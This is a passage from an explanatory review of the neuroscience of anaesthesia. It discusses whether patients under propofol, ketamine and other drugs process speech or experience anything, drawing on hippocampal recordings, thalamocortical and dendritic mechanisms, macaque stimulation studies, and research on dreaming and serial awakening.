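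The same referee asked whether the apparent response to meaning might come from hidden regularities in speech. For example, if speakers pause longer after nouns than after verbs, a neuron that responds only to pauses would seem to recognise nouns. Katlowitz and colleagues replied mainly with the new patients and the awake comparison. These make a fluke less likely but do not rule out this explanation, because the podcasts contained the same pauses for everyone. The team also found that neurons responded very strongly to how long each word lasted, which is a property of its sound, not its meaning. A more direct check would be to play a podcast in a language the patient doesn't know, which would have the same kinds of regularity but no meaning for her.

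One referee called the recognition of rare tones marginal, and another pointed out that it was statistically significant in only one of the two patients. Katlowitz and colleagues agreed that the effect was small but argued that what mattered was whether it differed from chance, which it did when they combined the patients. A referee also worried that their threshold for a response to tones was too lenient, since they reported responses in about 70% of neurons and a rat study had found less than 2%. The team had not measured how loud each tone was at the patient's ear, so it stopped claiming that neurons recognised pitch and said only that they distinguished the two tones.

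The improvement over ten minutes was harder to interpret. The team first called it learning, but the patients' depth of anaesthesia might have changed, or the probe might have lost some neurons and picked up others. Katlowitz and colleagues had no BIS records to check whether the depth had changed. They replied that the recordings were short and came from a stable part of the operation, and that their software had found no sign of neurons dropping out. A referee also suggested that the neurons might simply have become less responsive to the repeated tones. The team considered ten minutes too long for that, but the referee doubted that the timing known from sensory cortex applies to the hippocampus.

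By the end of the review, "plasticity" had replaced "learning" and "anesthetized" had replaced "unconscious" in the title *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*. "Plasticity" is a more neutral word for change, and "anesthetized" describes what the doctors did while leaving open what the patients experienced.

The claim that the brain predicts words also needs care, because words in a sentence depend on one another. Activity related to the current word will often be related to the next one even if the brain predicts nothing. Katlowitz and colleagues accepted in their replies that the finding did not necessarily show active prediction. Sameer Sheth, the neurosurgeon who led the work, went further in Baylor College of Medicine's press release, *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, saying that the brain "appears to anticipate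 what comes next in a story". The response to surprising words gives his view some support, but so far the evidence shows only that the hippocampus is sensitive to context.

By the final round, the referees were satisfied. *Nature* has since corrected the article twice, in June and again on 1 September (*Author Correction*, 2026). The replies to the referees predate both corrections, so some of their figures may differ from those in the corrected article.

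### Meaning without experience, or experience without memory

Katlowitz and colleagues conclude that the brain can process the meaning of speech without consciousness. But someone who favours the amnesia hypothesis could conclude from the same recordings that the patients consciously heard the podcast and later forgot it.

This view has some support, because the recordings from anaesthetised patients looked much like those from people who were certainly hearing the words. One referee also cited experiments in which researchers prevented awake people from consciously seeing a picture by hiding it behind another or flashing it very briefly. Neurons in the hippocampus responded differently depending on whether the person saw it. If the activity of these neurons tends to track conscious perception in awake people, it might also be a sign of conscious perception under propofol.

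The BIS range doesn't exclude this possibility, because responders in the forearm studies had similar readings. The patients' lack of memory doesn't exclude it either, since propofol can prevent people from remembering words they have just understood. Katlowitz and colleagues suggest that propofol's main effect here was on memory consolidation, which they think could explain the reports of implicit memory after surgery. The amnesia hypothesis predicts this pattern, in which the brain takes in speech but fails to store it.

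The case for processing without experience is stronger, though. Awake people can register a word they never noticed, so a response to meaning does not prove conscious hearing. People with severe damage to the hippocampus are plainly conscious, which suggests that experience depends mainly on activity elsewhere. Propofol greatly weakens responses to sound in the auditory and association cortex. The referee who raised the picture experiments proposed that the hippocampus may go on recognising patterns whether or not the person is conscious, while the cortical response to sound may be a partly separate process that depends much more on consciousness.

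Recognising that a tone is rare may not require a complex brain. Katlowitz and colleagues trained a small simulated network only to tell two tones apart, and found that its activity also distinguished rare tones from common ones. This result doesn't extend to language, but it weakens any argument that the anaesthetised brain's responses to tones are evidence of hidden experience.

However, the recordings can't show that comprehension survives without consciousness unless there is separate evidence that the patients were unconscious. Katlowitz and colleagues inferred that they were unconscious from the anaesthetic, but whether anaesthetics abolish consciousness is the question at issue. If one of the patients had been conscious and listening, her neurons would presumably have produced much the same data.

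The recordings should therefore make hidden experience seem slightly more likely, by an amount that depends on how often an unconscious brain would respond to meaning in this way. Suppose someone thought there was a 5% chance that a patient in this quiet phase of surgery was consciously hearing the podcast. If such responses were certain in a conscious patient and half as likely in an unconscious one, the chance would rise to about 10%. If unconscious brains nearly always respond this way, the chance would hardly change. Nobody knows how often they do, but the responses of awake people to words they didn't notice suggest that it isn't very rare.

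A better experiment would combine such recordings with the isolated forearm technique and mix commands into the podcast. Researchers could then compare hippocampal activity in patients who squeezed and patients who didn't. If word meanings affected the neurons equally in both groups, such activity couldn't be used to tell whether a patient can hear. If they affected the neurons mainly in patients who squeezed, the similarity between Katlowitz's anaesthetised and awake patients would be much more worrying.

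## How anaesthetics disconnect the thalamus and cortex

Under propofol, a sound still sets off activity in the auditory cortex, but most of that activity fades before it reaches the association areas. This is partly because the thalamus and cortex are connected in loops, which most anaesthetics weaken at several points without silencing the neurons in them.

Researchers often say that anaesthetics "disconnect" the brain, which can mean either that the brain loses contact with the world, as it does in a dream, or that brain areas stop influencing one another. Dreamers still have experiences, so only the second kind of disconnection bears directly on whether experience stops.

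### The loop in a waking brain

The thalamus sits in the middle of the brain and consists of many clusters of neurons called nuclei. First-order nuclei relay signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the primary sensory areas of the cortex. Higher-order nuclei get much of their input from the cortex and send their output back to it, which gives one cortical area an indirect route to another. Nuclei in the central thalamus send fibres to wide areas of the cortex and help keep it aroused.

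Within the cortex, feedforward signals travel from sensory areas towards association areas, and feedback signals travel the other way. The two meet in the pyramidal neurons of layer 5 of the cortex, whose six layers are numbered from the surface down. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe how these cells combine the two kinds of signal. A neuron receives its input through branching fibres called dendrites. Sensory signals can drive a layer 5 cell through dendrites near its cell body. Its apical dendrite extends up to layer 1, where most of the incoming signals are feedback from higher areas of the cortex and thalamus.

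A signal that arrives so far from the cell body would normally fade on the way down, but the cell can prevent this with two kinds of electrical surge. If enough synapses on one fine branch are active together, their NMDA receptors produce a local surge called an NMDA spike. One spike seldom makes the cell fire, but several on different branches can open calcium channels near the point where the apical dendrite first divides. The resulting calcium spike makes the cell body fire a burst. Layer 5 cells send their output to other cortical areas, the brainstem, the spinal cord and the higher-order thalamus, which projects back to them, completing the loop.

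### A weaker relay

Anaesthetics reduce the signals that the first-order nuclei pass on. *Propofol suppresses synaptic responsiveness of somatosensory relay neurons to excitatory input* reports that the drug reduced firing in every thalamic neuron tested. Isoflurane shortens the thalamic response. Kordas found that moving a rat's whisker produced a sustained response under lighter anaesthesia but only a brief initial burst at high concentrations. Blocking GABA-A receptors in the thalamus, or stimulating its glutamate receptors, restored the sustained response in most neurons, so the shortening must have arisen largely in the thalamus itself.

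A weaker thalamic relay could explain why a patient doesn't hear the surgeon, but not why she would have no experience at all, since the cortex can generate dreams with very little input. Early theories nevertheless emphasised the relay. *Windows to Consciousness*, a review of the frontal and parietal cortex under anaesthesia, describes this emphasis as one-sided and suggests that anaesthetics reduce arousal through structures below the cortex but degrade the contents of experience mainly by acting on the cortex.

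### Slow waves and their plateau

As propofol takes effect, cortical neurons begin to alternate about once a second between Up states, in which they can fire, and Down states, in which they hardly fire. Kordas reviews recordings from inside the skull in which patients stopped responding soon after a rhythm slower than 1 Hz appeared. Neighbouring neurons were still coordinated to within milliseconds, and they could still fire during part of each cycle. But distant regions reached that part of the cycle at different times, so one region might send signals while another was unable to respond. In other recordings, from people and cats, higher doses confined firing to a narrower part of the cycle.

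This alternation appears in the scalp EEG as large slow waves. In *Slow-wave activity saturation and thalamocortical isolation during propofol anesthesia in humans*, Ní Mhuircheartaigh, Warnaby and colleagues gave 16 volunteers increasing amounts of propofol. The slow waves kept growing after the volunteers stopped responding, then levelled off at a height that differed from person to person, even though the drug concentration was still rising.

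The team scanned 12 of the volunteers with functional MRI while stimulating their senses. As the slow waves approached their plateau, the thalamocortical system stopped responding to the stimuli, but the thalamus and cortex kept exchanging activity. A separate cortical network that includes the precuneus responded to every kind of stimulus, so some sensory information was evidently still reaching the cortex, though not by the usual route.

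The same group then looked for the plateau in patients. *Investigation of Slow wave Activity Saturation* analyses 393 EEG recordings, including the original 16, and finds a plateau during induction in 92% of people. In the volunteers, the plateau came at a propofol concentration about 1 microgram per millilitre higher than the one at which they stopped responding. A person who has just stopped responding may therefore need considerably more of the drug before her thalamocortical system stops reacting to sounds and painful stimuli, and until then she might hear or feel things without answering.

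The dose at the plateau varied widely. With sevoflurane alone it averaged 0.7 of the minimum alveolar concentration, but individual patients ranged from 0.24 to 0.9. Half of the volunteers on a very slow propofol infusion had reached the plateau by an estimated 2.7 micrograms per millilitre, compared with 0.82 for surgical patients who received propofol quickly and with other drugs. Opioids lowered the concentration needed. Paralysing drugs made no detectable difference in a comparison of 145 patients who received them with 85 who didn't. This doesn't support Pandit's idea that paralysis rouses the brain, but it is a weak test because the recordings at induction came before the first incision.

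Both papers propose the plateau as a personal target for dosing, the point at which a particular patient stops perceiving. This is attractive because patients differ so much, but the evidence linking the plateau to perception comes from scans of only 12 people. Even if the link holds, the plateau marks a loss of contact with the world, and the internal exchange that continued in the scanner could have accompanied a dream.

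Slow waves also don't simply follow the amount of drug in the brain. While waking up, about a third of patients kept large slow waves until around when they responded again, with very little anaesthetic left. They tended to be older and were more often confused afterwards. *Investigation of Slow wave Activity Saturation* attributes this to "neural inertia", the brain's resistance to changing state, which earlier experiments had found in animals.

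### The loss of feedback

Anaesthetics weaken feedback signalling more than feedforward signalling. Kordas describes a study of 18 surgical patients. While they were awake, the frontal cortex influenced the parietal cortex (feedback) more than the parietal cortex influenced the frontal (feedforward). Propofol or sevoflurane weakened the feedback and narrowed the difference between the two directions, and the waking pattern returned when the patients responded again. Such studies infer the direction of influence statistically from recordings of the two regions, so they can't show which nerve fibres have stopped working.

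In animals, researchers can stimulate the fibres directly. Murphy, Krause and Banks (2019), in *Selective effects of isoflurane on cortico-cortical feedback afferent responses*, studied mouse cortex outside the primary sensory areas. They compared four kinds of input, including feedforward fibres from other cortical areas and two sets of fibres from the thalamus, and found that isoflurane weakened the response to cortical feedback most. Kordas also reviews work on the auditory cortex of rodents given enough isoflurane to abolish the righting reflex. Responses to sound were normal or larger, while feedback triggered by visual stimulation fell sharply.

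In a 2020 study of mice, Suzuki and Matthew Larkum traced part of the disconnection to single cells. They built an optical probe that activated the tips of apical dendrites with light, imitating incoming feedback, and measured how far the signal travelled towards the cell body. In awake mice, the signal quickly made the cells fire. Under isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, it died out along the dendrite and the cells fired little or not at all. By contrast, Suzuki and Aru point out that many earlier studies had found that sensory input arriving near the cell body could still make cells fire under anaesthesia.

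The decoupling doesn't require an anaesthetic. According to a summary by ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, blocking either metabotropic glutamate receptors or acetylcholine receptors had the same effect, as did inactivating the higher-order thalamus. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* identifies the inactivated part of the thalamus as the posteromedial nucleus. If the thalamus is inactive, feedback to the cortex therefore loses its effect even where the dendrites are intact.

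### Layer 5 cells fire together

Decoupled cells still fire under anaesthesia. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, imaged different types of cortical cell in nine awake mice and eight under each anaesthetic. Every anaesthetic they tried made layer 5 pyramidal neurons fire together across large distances, but no other cell type synchronised consistently. The synchrony began as the mice lost consciousness and ended as they regained it, though the team could judge consciousness only from outward signs.

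The University of Basel's *When unconscious, the brain is anything but "silent"* (2022) compares the layer 5 cells to a football crowd that stops holding separate conversations and starts to chant. The crowd gets louder but conveys less. Neurons that fire in synchrony also convey less. Ten cells that fire independently can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of firing and silence at any moment, but only two if they always fire together. Real synchrony is partial, so the loss is less extreme, but it affects the cells that carry most of the cortex's output.

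The cortical cells that send input to layer 5 did not become synchronised, so the pattern probably arises within layer 5 or comes from below the cortex. Bharioke and colleagues also found that the apical dendrites were active together but out of step with their own cell bodies, whereas the dendrites near the cell body stayed in step with it. This fits Suzuki and Larkum's result well, and it came from the cells' own activity rather than activity triggered by flashes of light.

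Suzuki and Aru go further with their Dendritic Integration Theory, in which the coupling between the apical dendrite and the cell body is the switch for consciousness, because activity can't circulate through the thalamocortical loops without it. They note that apical dendrites also decouple from cell bodies in sleep during spindles, which are bursts of waves that occur outside REM sleep. They also cite an experiment in which activating acetylcholine receptors in the medial prefrontal cortex made animals wake sooner from anaesthesia, as the theory predicts. But acetylcholine has many effects on the cortex besides restoring this coupling, so a decisive experiment would need to restore the coupling without changing anything else.

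### Strong coupling with little to carry

Anaesthetics can disrupt communication between brain areas while making some of their activity more coordinated. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021) recorded from the thalamus and from frontal, parietal and temporal cortex in macaques. Under propofol, activity in these areas became less coordinated at frequencies above 4 Hz but more coordinated in the slow waves. These waves are too slow and repetitive to convey much, even when they link two areas tightly.

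*Propofol induced loss of consciousness* reports that, in recordings from people, alpha waves grew stronger in both a part of the thalamus concerned with movement and the cortex connected with it, while the coordination between them weakened. Kordas describes alpha waves that became well coordinated under propofol in a different pathway, between the thalamus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Strong alpha waves in two places are therefore not evidence that the two are communicating, and a result from one thalamic pathway may not apply to another.

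Thalamic activity may also be a better indicator of contact with the world than of experience. Kordas reviews a randomised study of 160 healthy men in which the thalamus used less glucose when the men were disconnected from their surroundings than when they were connected, whether they received propofol, sevoflurane or dexmedetomidine. Yet most of the volunteers who became disconnected on dexmedetomidine described dream-like experiences, so reduced thalamic activity doesn't show that experience has stopped.

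A breakdown of communication within the cortex is more relevant, but researchers need a theory of consciousness to infer from it that experience is absent. Several leading theories would support that inference. Suzuki and Aru argue that dendritic coupling could control the feedback that recurrent processing theory requires, the wide broadcasting of information in global workspace theory, or the integration of information in integrated information theory. If any of these theories is right, and dendritic coupling controls the process that theory requires, the changes under propofol remove something that experience needs.

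All three theories locate experience mainly in the cortex and its loops, and Suzuki and Aru acknowledge evidence against this. Cats and rats without a cortex behave almost like intact animals, though this does not show that they feel anything. Epilepsy patients have remained conscious after surgeons removed large parts of their cortex, but they had plenty of it left. If structures below the cortex can support some simple kind of feeling, disrupting the cortex would not be enough to abolish it.

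### Waking macaques with a current

If the loss of thalamocortical communication makes an animal unresponsive, restoring that communication should wake it even with the drug still in its blood. Several teams have tested this in macaques by passing a current through the central thalamus. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues reported that stimulating the central lateral nucleus roused macaques from stable anaesthesia. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* shows results from 90 stimulation sites in one of its macaques. How far the animal woke depended on where the electrodes were.

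Bastos and colleagues got a similar result under propofol. Stimulating the central thalamus restored waking behaviour, weakened the slow waves and brought back faster rhythms and more firing throughout the cortex. In the summary published with *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, the referees point out that the current was high. A strong current can spread to neighbouring tissue, so the experiment needs a comparison site.

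In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022) woke anaesthetised macaques by passing current through the central thalamus. The animals became unresponsive again when the current was turned off. During stimulation, activity rose in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex, and the animals' brains again responded to violations of a longer pattern of sounds, a response in the local-global test that propofol usually abolishes. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus, which belongs mainly to the motor system, did not wake them.

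This control is incomplete because, according to *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans*, Tasserie's team did not run the sound test during ventrolateral stimulation. The comparison shows that waking depends on the stimulation site, but not whether recovery of the brain's response to sound patterns does too. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* later analysed existing brain scans of macaques on propofol, with and without thalamic stimulation. According to Kordas, only central stimulation undid the drug's effect on the large-scale organisation of cortical activity.

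In the stimulation experiments, brain activity and behaviour recovered together when the current came on, even though propofol was still present. This is convincing evidence that the slow waves and lost coordination under propofol are connected to the animal's unresponsiveness, rather than unrelated side effects of the drug. It also counts against the view that propofol only blocks memory, since restoring memory alone would not open a macaque's eyes.

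But the experiments don't show that the macaques had no experiences before the current woke them. When a sleeper is shaken awake mid-dream, her eyes open, her cortex responds to sound again and she starts to answer questions, although she was having experiences all along. Macaques can't describe what they experienced, so the test would be more informative in patients who already had electrodes in the central thalamus. Researchers could wake them briefly during an infusion and immediately ask what they had just experienced, though the drug might still have erased some of it.

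Suzuki and Aru stress that central thalamic stimulation has only partly restored consciousness, both in anaesthetised monkeys and in minimally conscious patients with severe brain injuries. They take this as a sign that the cortex matters as well. *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* (Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that such stimulation can raise or lower consciousness, depending on its target and parameters.

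Restoring steady firing in the cortex may not be enough to restore behaviour. Kordas describes an experiment in which a genetic technique replaced slow waves with steady firing in one hemisphere of anaesthetised animals, but they remained unresponsive. Their behaviour alone can't show whether steady firing in half the cortex is too little for consciousness or supported some experience that the animals could not express.

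### A small site in the brainstem

Researchers have produced a state that looks like general anaesthesia in rodents by injecting a drug into one spot in the upper brainstem, the mesopontine tegmental anaesthesia area, rather than exposing the whole brain to it. The drug, muscimol, activates GABA-A receptors and so inhibits neurons. Kordas reports that the animals stayed anaesthetised when the drug reached only about 1,900 neurons or fewer, and that moving the injection by half a millimetre abolished the effect. The cells in this area also respond to propofol and to pentobarbital, a barbiturate.

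The site lies in the reticular formation, the network that Dennett thought general anaesthetics suppress. The finding gives his proposal some support and shows that a drug can change what the cortex does without acting on it directly. It doesn't show that propofol works mainly through this site in patients, because propofol reaches the whole brain and also acts directly on the thalamus and cortex.

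The thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, normally inhibits the other thalamic nuclei. In mice under deep anaesthesia, activating hypothalamic cells that suppress this sheet freed the thalamus from this inhibition and also aroused the cortex for as long as the stimulation lasted.

In the muscimol experiment, an injection put animals into an anaesthetised state without any anaesthetic in the cortex. However, the researchers identified this state by the animals' behaviour, so the animals might still have been having something like a dream.

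### Ketamine rearranges the circuits

Ketamine can make a person unresponsive without producing the propofol pattern. It blocks HCN1 channels, which help set how excitable a neuron is, as well as NMDA receptors. The HCN1 channels matter for its anaesthetic effect. Kordas reports that mice with these channels deleted only from excitatory forebrain neurons needed about 31% more ketamine to lose the righting reflex.

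Ketamine changes which neurons are active more than it changes how many. In one imaging study of the mouse cortex, many active cells went quiet after ketamine, while many silent ones started firing. A study that measured only the average firing rate might miss this change. Another imaging study compared isoflurane, propofol and ketamine at doses that sedated mice equally. All three reduced average activity, but ketamine increased it in a larger subset of excitatory cells. The two studies' results appear to conflict for inhibitory cells that contain somatostatin, which were less active in the first study and partly more active in the second.

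Ketamine has one effect that may be specific to dissociation, the feeling of detachment from one's body and surroundings. In mice, it makes layer 5 cells in the retrosplenial cortex, at the back of the brain near the midline, fire in a rhythm of 1 to 3 Hz. Using light to drive the same rhythm without the drug made the mice behave as if dissociated. A patient with epilepsy had a similar rhythm in the corresponding region when reporting feelings of dissociation. A slow rhythm in one region can therefore accompany a strange experience, whereas under propofol slow waves spread over most of the cortex.

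The effects on whole networks also differ, as the following comparison from Kordas, Bonhomme and colleagues, and Suzuki and Aru shows:

| Part of the circuit | Propofol and inhaled anaesthetics | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal-to-parietal feedback | Weaker once patients stop responding | Also weaker |
| Fast and slow rhythms | Large slow waves around the loss of responsiveness | More gamma and less alpha; slow waves mainly at deeper doses |
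| Networks of association cortex | Widespread loss of connections, including with the thalamus | Default mode network disrupted, executive control network largely spared |
| Sensory networks | Largely preserved | Largely preserved |
| Apical dendrites and cell bodies | Decoupled by isoflurane in mice | Decoupled by ketamine with xylazine in mice; more strongly coupled by ketamine in other experiments |

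Findings with ketamine make it hard to treat lost feedback as a sign of lost experience. In surgical patients who became unresponsive on ketamine, frontal-to-parietal feedback fell much as it does under propofol. Yet volunteers who become unresponsive on ketamine often describe long, vivid experiences afterwards. The patients and volunteers were different people, so perhaps the patients experienced nothing. A simpler reading is that weak frontal feedback accompanies a loss of contact with the world, during which experience can continue.

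If dendritic decoupling switches consciousness off, ketamine shouldn't cause it, because ketamine leaves people dreaming. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons* lists ketamine among the drugs that reduce the excitability of apical dendrites, but Suzuki and Larkum used it together with xylazine, a veterinary sedative that acts on the same receptors as dexmedetomidine. At concentrations like those in patients, ketamine's effect on HCN1 channels strengthened the coupling. Xylazine may have caused the decoupling, or the mixture may have put the mice into a much deeper state than the one in which people report experiences. Testing ketamine alone in living mice, at several doses, would help to decide between these explanations.

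The rest of the pattern also depends on dose. In macaques, ketamine first shifted activity between the beta and gamma rhythms, and slow oscillations appeared only as the anaesthesia deepened. In rats, the cortex's response to an electrical pulse was almost as complex as in wakefulness at the lowest dose that abolished behavioural responses, but simpler at twice that dose. Vivid reports after a light dose of ketamine are therefore weak evidence about what a patient experiences under a much larger one.

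## Dreaming under sedation and anaesthesia

People also dream under anaesthetics other than ketamine. Patients wake from propofol and inhaled anaesthetics remembering dreams about beaches, relatives and work. In some experiments, most of the volunteers who had stopped responding described an experience when researchers woke them. These reports are the best evidence that disconnected consciousness occurs under anaesthetics, since the isolated forearm technique can't detect it. Establishing when the dreams took place is much harder.

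### When a dream happened

Investigators often ask about dreams after surgery as part of the Brice interview. Brice and colleagues defined a dream as any experience, other than awareness, that the patient remembered and thought had occurred between induction and the first moment of consciousness afterwards. This definition relies on patients to judge when they dreamed, which they can hardly do. A thirty-second dream as the drug wore off might seem to have filled the whole operation.

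Some volunteer experiments have a similar problem. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* discusses one in which the researchers raised the drug concentration gradually, and points out that the volunteers may have had their experiences while it was still very low. It also argues that surgical patients probably dream as they emerge from the anaesthetic.

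*Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants, and several of its findings fit this view. Of 12 studies that examined the anaesthetic's duration, 11 found no relation to dreaming. If patients dreamt throughout and remembered it, longer operations should produce more dreamers. EEG monitor readings during the operation mostly did not predict who would dream, but in both studies that checked, dreamers had higher readings as they woke. One of these, by Leslie and colleagues (2009), found more fast activity and fewer spindles in dreamers' EEGs in the last few minutes before waking.

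Most dreams that patients report after surgery therefore probably occur during emergence, but these findings don't prove it. The pattern would be the same if patients dreamt for two hours and remembered only the last minute. Fast EEG activity on waking might also help people remember a dream without having caused it.

Serial awakening gives a much better estimate of when an experience occurred, because researchers question the volunteer while the drug is still at a steady level. The method works only at doses from which a person can be woken.

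### Dreams after surgery

The proportion of people who report a dream varies enormously, even for a single drug. Sikka and colleagues give these ranges for adults:

| Drug | Patients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 0 to 95% | 44 to 100% |
| Propofol | 0 to 64% | 0 to 77% |
| Inhaled anaesthetics | 0 to 60%, mostly 3 to 8% | 11 to 60% (sevoflurane) |
| Dexmedetomidine | 3 to 41% | 36 to 93% |
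| Xenon | No figure | 0 to 70% |

Large clinical studies typically find that 3 to 8% of patients report dreaming. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), in *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, found that 7.6% of 300 surgical patients in Oman reported dreaming and 0.3% reported awareness. Smaller studies often find higher rates. In *The effect of preoperative suggestions on perioperative dreams and dream recalls*, a trial in facial and jaw surgery, 28 of the 80 patients in the control group (35%) reported a dream.

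Sikka and colleagues argue that patients in large clinical trials report fewer dreams than volunteers in experiments because they forget them, not because they dream less. Patients often wake amid noise and are interviewed late, while researchers question volunteers immediately. This explanation is plausible, but volunteers also tend to receive a single drug at a lower dose, and they know they will be asked about their experiences.

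Differences between drugs are clearest for ketamine. Every clinical study in which at least 65% of patients reported dreams used either ketamine or its relative etoxadrol. Propofol produced more dream reports than the alternative in seven of 13 comparisons, fewer in one, and about the same number in five. In the jaw surgery trial, dreams were about as common with etomidate and sevoflurane (40%) as with propofol throughout (39%). The evidence on dexmedetomidine is mixed. Volunteers on it report many dreams, but surgical patients reported fewer when it was added to propofol.

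In a study of elective surgery by Leslie and colleagues (2007), which the review summarises, patients who reported dreaming under anaesthesia were younger and healthier than other patients, remembered more dreams at home, and opened their eyes sooner after the operation. Three of four studies of suggestion found more dreams when staff had encouraged patients to imagine a favourite place before induction. Sikka's own group combined such preparation with propofol, a quiet, EEG-guided awakening and an immediate interview, and 93% of patients reported a dream. Ordinary interviews may therefore miss many dreams, though a slow, peaceful awakening might also cause dreams.

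Most of the dreams are pleasant and ordinary. Only nine of the 90 studies that described adult patients' dreams found more unpleasant dreams than pleasant ones. Patients dream about family, holidays, work and often the hospital itself. Ketamine more often causes a sense of floating, intense colours, distorted time or a feeling of having left the body. Nightmares are rare, but patients who had unpleasant dreams were less willing to have the same anaesthetic again.

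Sikka and colleagues argue that a dream is not a sign that the anaesthetic was too light, as some clinicians believe. Monitor readings support them, because most studies found no relation between dreaming and depth of anaesthesia, and the rest found more dreams at deeper levels. Their claim that dreaming is unrelated to awareness is less well supported. They rate the evidence on this point as insufficient, and they list a study of 6,991 patients in which dreaming and awareness were associated.

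### Waking volunteers while the drug is running

The most detailed serial-awakening results come from the University of Turku in Finland. In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, the researchers gave 39 healthy men increasing doses of either dexmedetomidine or propofol. They counted a man as unresponsive when he failed to react to any of ten sentences, each of which he was supposed to answer by squeezing his left or right hand.

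After a brain scan, someone called each man's name and nudged his shoulder while the infusion continued. If he woke, the researchers immediately asked whether he had dreamed, scanned him again, and held a full interview about seven and a half minutes after the first question. Some men became unresponsive a second time at the same dose and repeated the procedure. Finally, the researchers raised the dose by 50%, stopped the infusion, and interviewed the men once they had recovered. About 18 weeks later, they interviewed most of the men in the same way after non-REM sleep.

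| | Dexmedetomidine | Propofol | Non-REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 46 | 30 | 73 |
| Experience with specific content | 31 (67%) | 22 (73%) | 47 (64%) |
| Sense of having experienced something, content lost | 7 (15%) | 0 | 5 (7%) |
| Nothing | 8 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 21 (29%) |
| *Among reports with content:* | | | |
| Dream unrelated to the experiment | 16 (52%) | 17 (77%) | 24 (51%) |
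| Research setting, as he might have remembered it | 27 (87%) | 20 (91%) | 37 (79%) |
| Awareness of the surroundings | 1 (3%) | 2 (9%) | 3 (6%) |

(A single report could contain more than one kind of content.)

Most reports included the setting, but usually with details the men could have drawn from memory. One dreamt that his girlfriend was sitting beside him on the scanner bed, discussing their holiday plans. The team classed a report as awareness only if it included something the man could not have anticipated, as three of the 53 reports with content did. Some of the others may have mixed real perceptions into a dream, so three is a minimum. A more cautious estimate of disconnected experience counts only dreams unrelated to the experiment, which the men reported in 33 of the 76 interviews (43%).

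Other studies disagree about how common each kind of report is. According to Sikka and colleagues, a serial-awakening study by Casey and colleagues (2022) found a dream rate of only about 16% under propofol, but also an awareness rate of 44%, the highest of any volunteer experiment. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, an overwhelming majority of awakenings under deep propofol sedation produced reports of experience. Differences in dose and in how researchers classify reports probably explain some of this disagreement.

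Even on the lower figures, unresponsiveness at sedative doses is not good evidence that experience has stopped. This supports the amnesia hypothesis, because people who would probably have remembered little the next day had been experiencing something. But if the drugs had blocked only memory, the men should have woken remembering the scanner and the voice reading the sentences. Most instead described a dream or a remembered version of the room, so the drugs had also largely stopped them from perceiving their surroundings.

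### EEG patterns before waking

Casey and colleagues took the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening and sorted the recordings by what the volunteers reported. They looked for patterns under dexmedetomidine, then tested those patterns under propofol and in natural sleep.

Disconnected experience came with more slow activity over the front and middle of the brain, and less fast activity over the temporal and frontal regions, than connected experience. When people reported no experience, fast activity was even weaker relative to slow activity, especially along the midline in the cingulate cortex and in part of the left parietal lobe. Losing contact with the world and having nothing to report therefore seem to go with different changes in the brain.

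The group later used the same data to test ten published EEG markers of unconsciousness. One, transfer entropy, measures how much activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. Transfer entropy from the front of the brain to the back fell when people became disconnected, but did not fall further when they reported no experience. This supports the suggestion that weak frontal feedback under ketamine marks a loss of contact with the surroundings, during which people can dream.

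Two other markers did differ: when people reported no experience, the EEG was more regular than during dreaming, and its power fell more steeply from low to high frequencies. But Kordas notes that none of the ten markers was specific to the presence or absence of experience. Most also changed when people merely became disconnected, so a monitor based on one of them could misclassify a dreaming patient as having no experience.

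"Feedback" can also mean different things in different analyses. When the same group played tones to volunteers on dexmedetomidine, the brains of those who were disconnected responded similarly to common and rare tones. In a model of the auditory network, the estimated feedback during the common tones had become stronger.

Many studies that compare dreaming with the absence of experience also compare different drugs. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* analysed the EEG response to a magnetic pulse. The alpha part of the response shrank under ketamine, when people dreamt, and the low-gamma part shrank under propofol, when people reported nothing. As Sikka and colleagues point out, only the people on ketamine in that dataset had dreamt, so either change could be an effect of the drug. The repeated-awakening study compared reports under propofol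 alone, and its complexity measures did not distinguish awakenings with experience from those without.

Casey's results make it less likely that every empty report was a forgotten dream. If they all were, one might expect brain activity just before waking to look the same whether or not people reported a dream. But the EEG was slower before empty reports, although this might reflect a brain that was still dreaming but less able to form a memory.

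### The 160-man imaging study

Comparing a drugged brain with an undrugged one can't separate the effects of losing contact with the surroundings from the drug's many other effects. In *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, the Turku researchers tried to avoid this by giving everyone in each drug group the same dose, chosen so that about half would stop responding. They randomly assigned 160 healthy men to propofol (1.7 micrograms per millilitre), dexmedetomidine (1.5 nanograms per millilitre), sevoflurane (0.9% of exhaled air), S-ketamine (0.75 micrograms per millilitre) or saline. S-ketamine is one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms.

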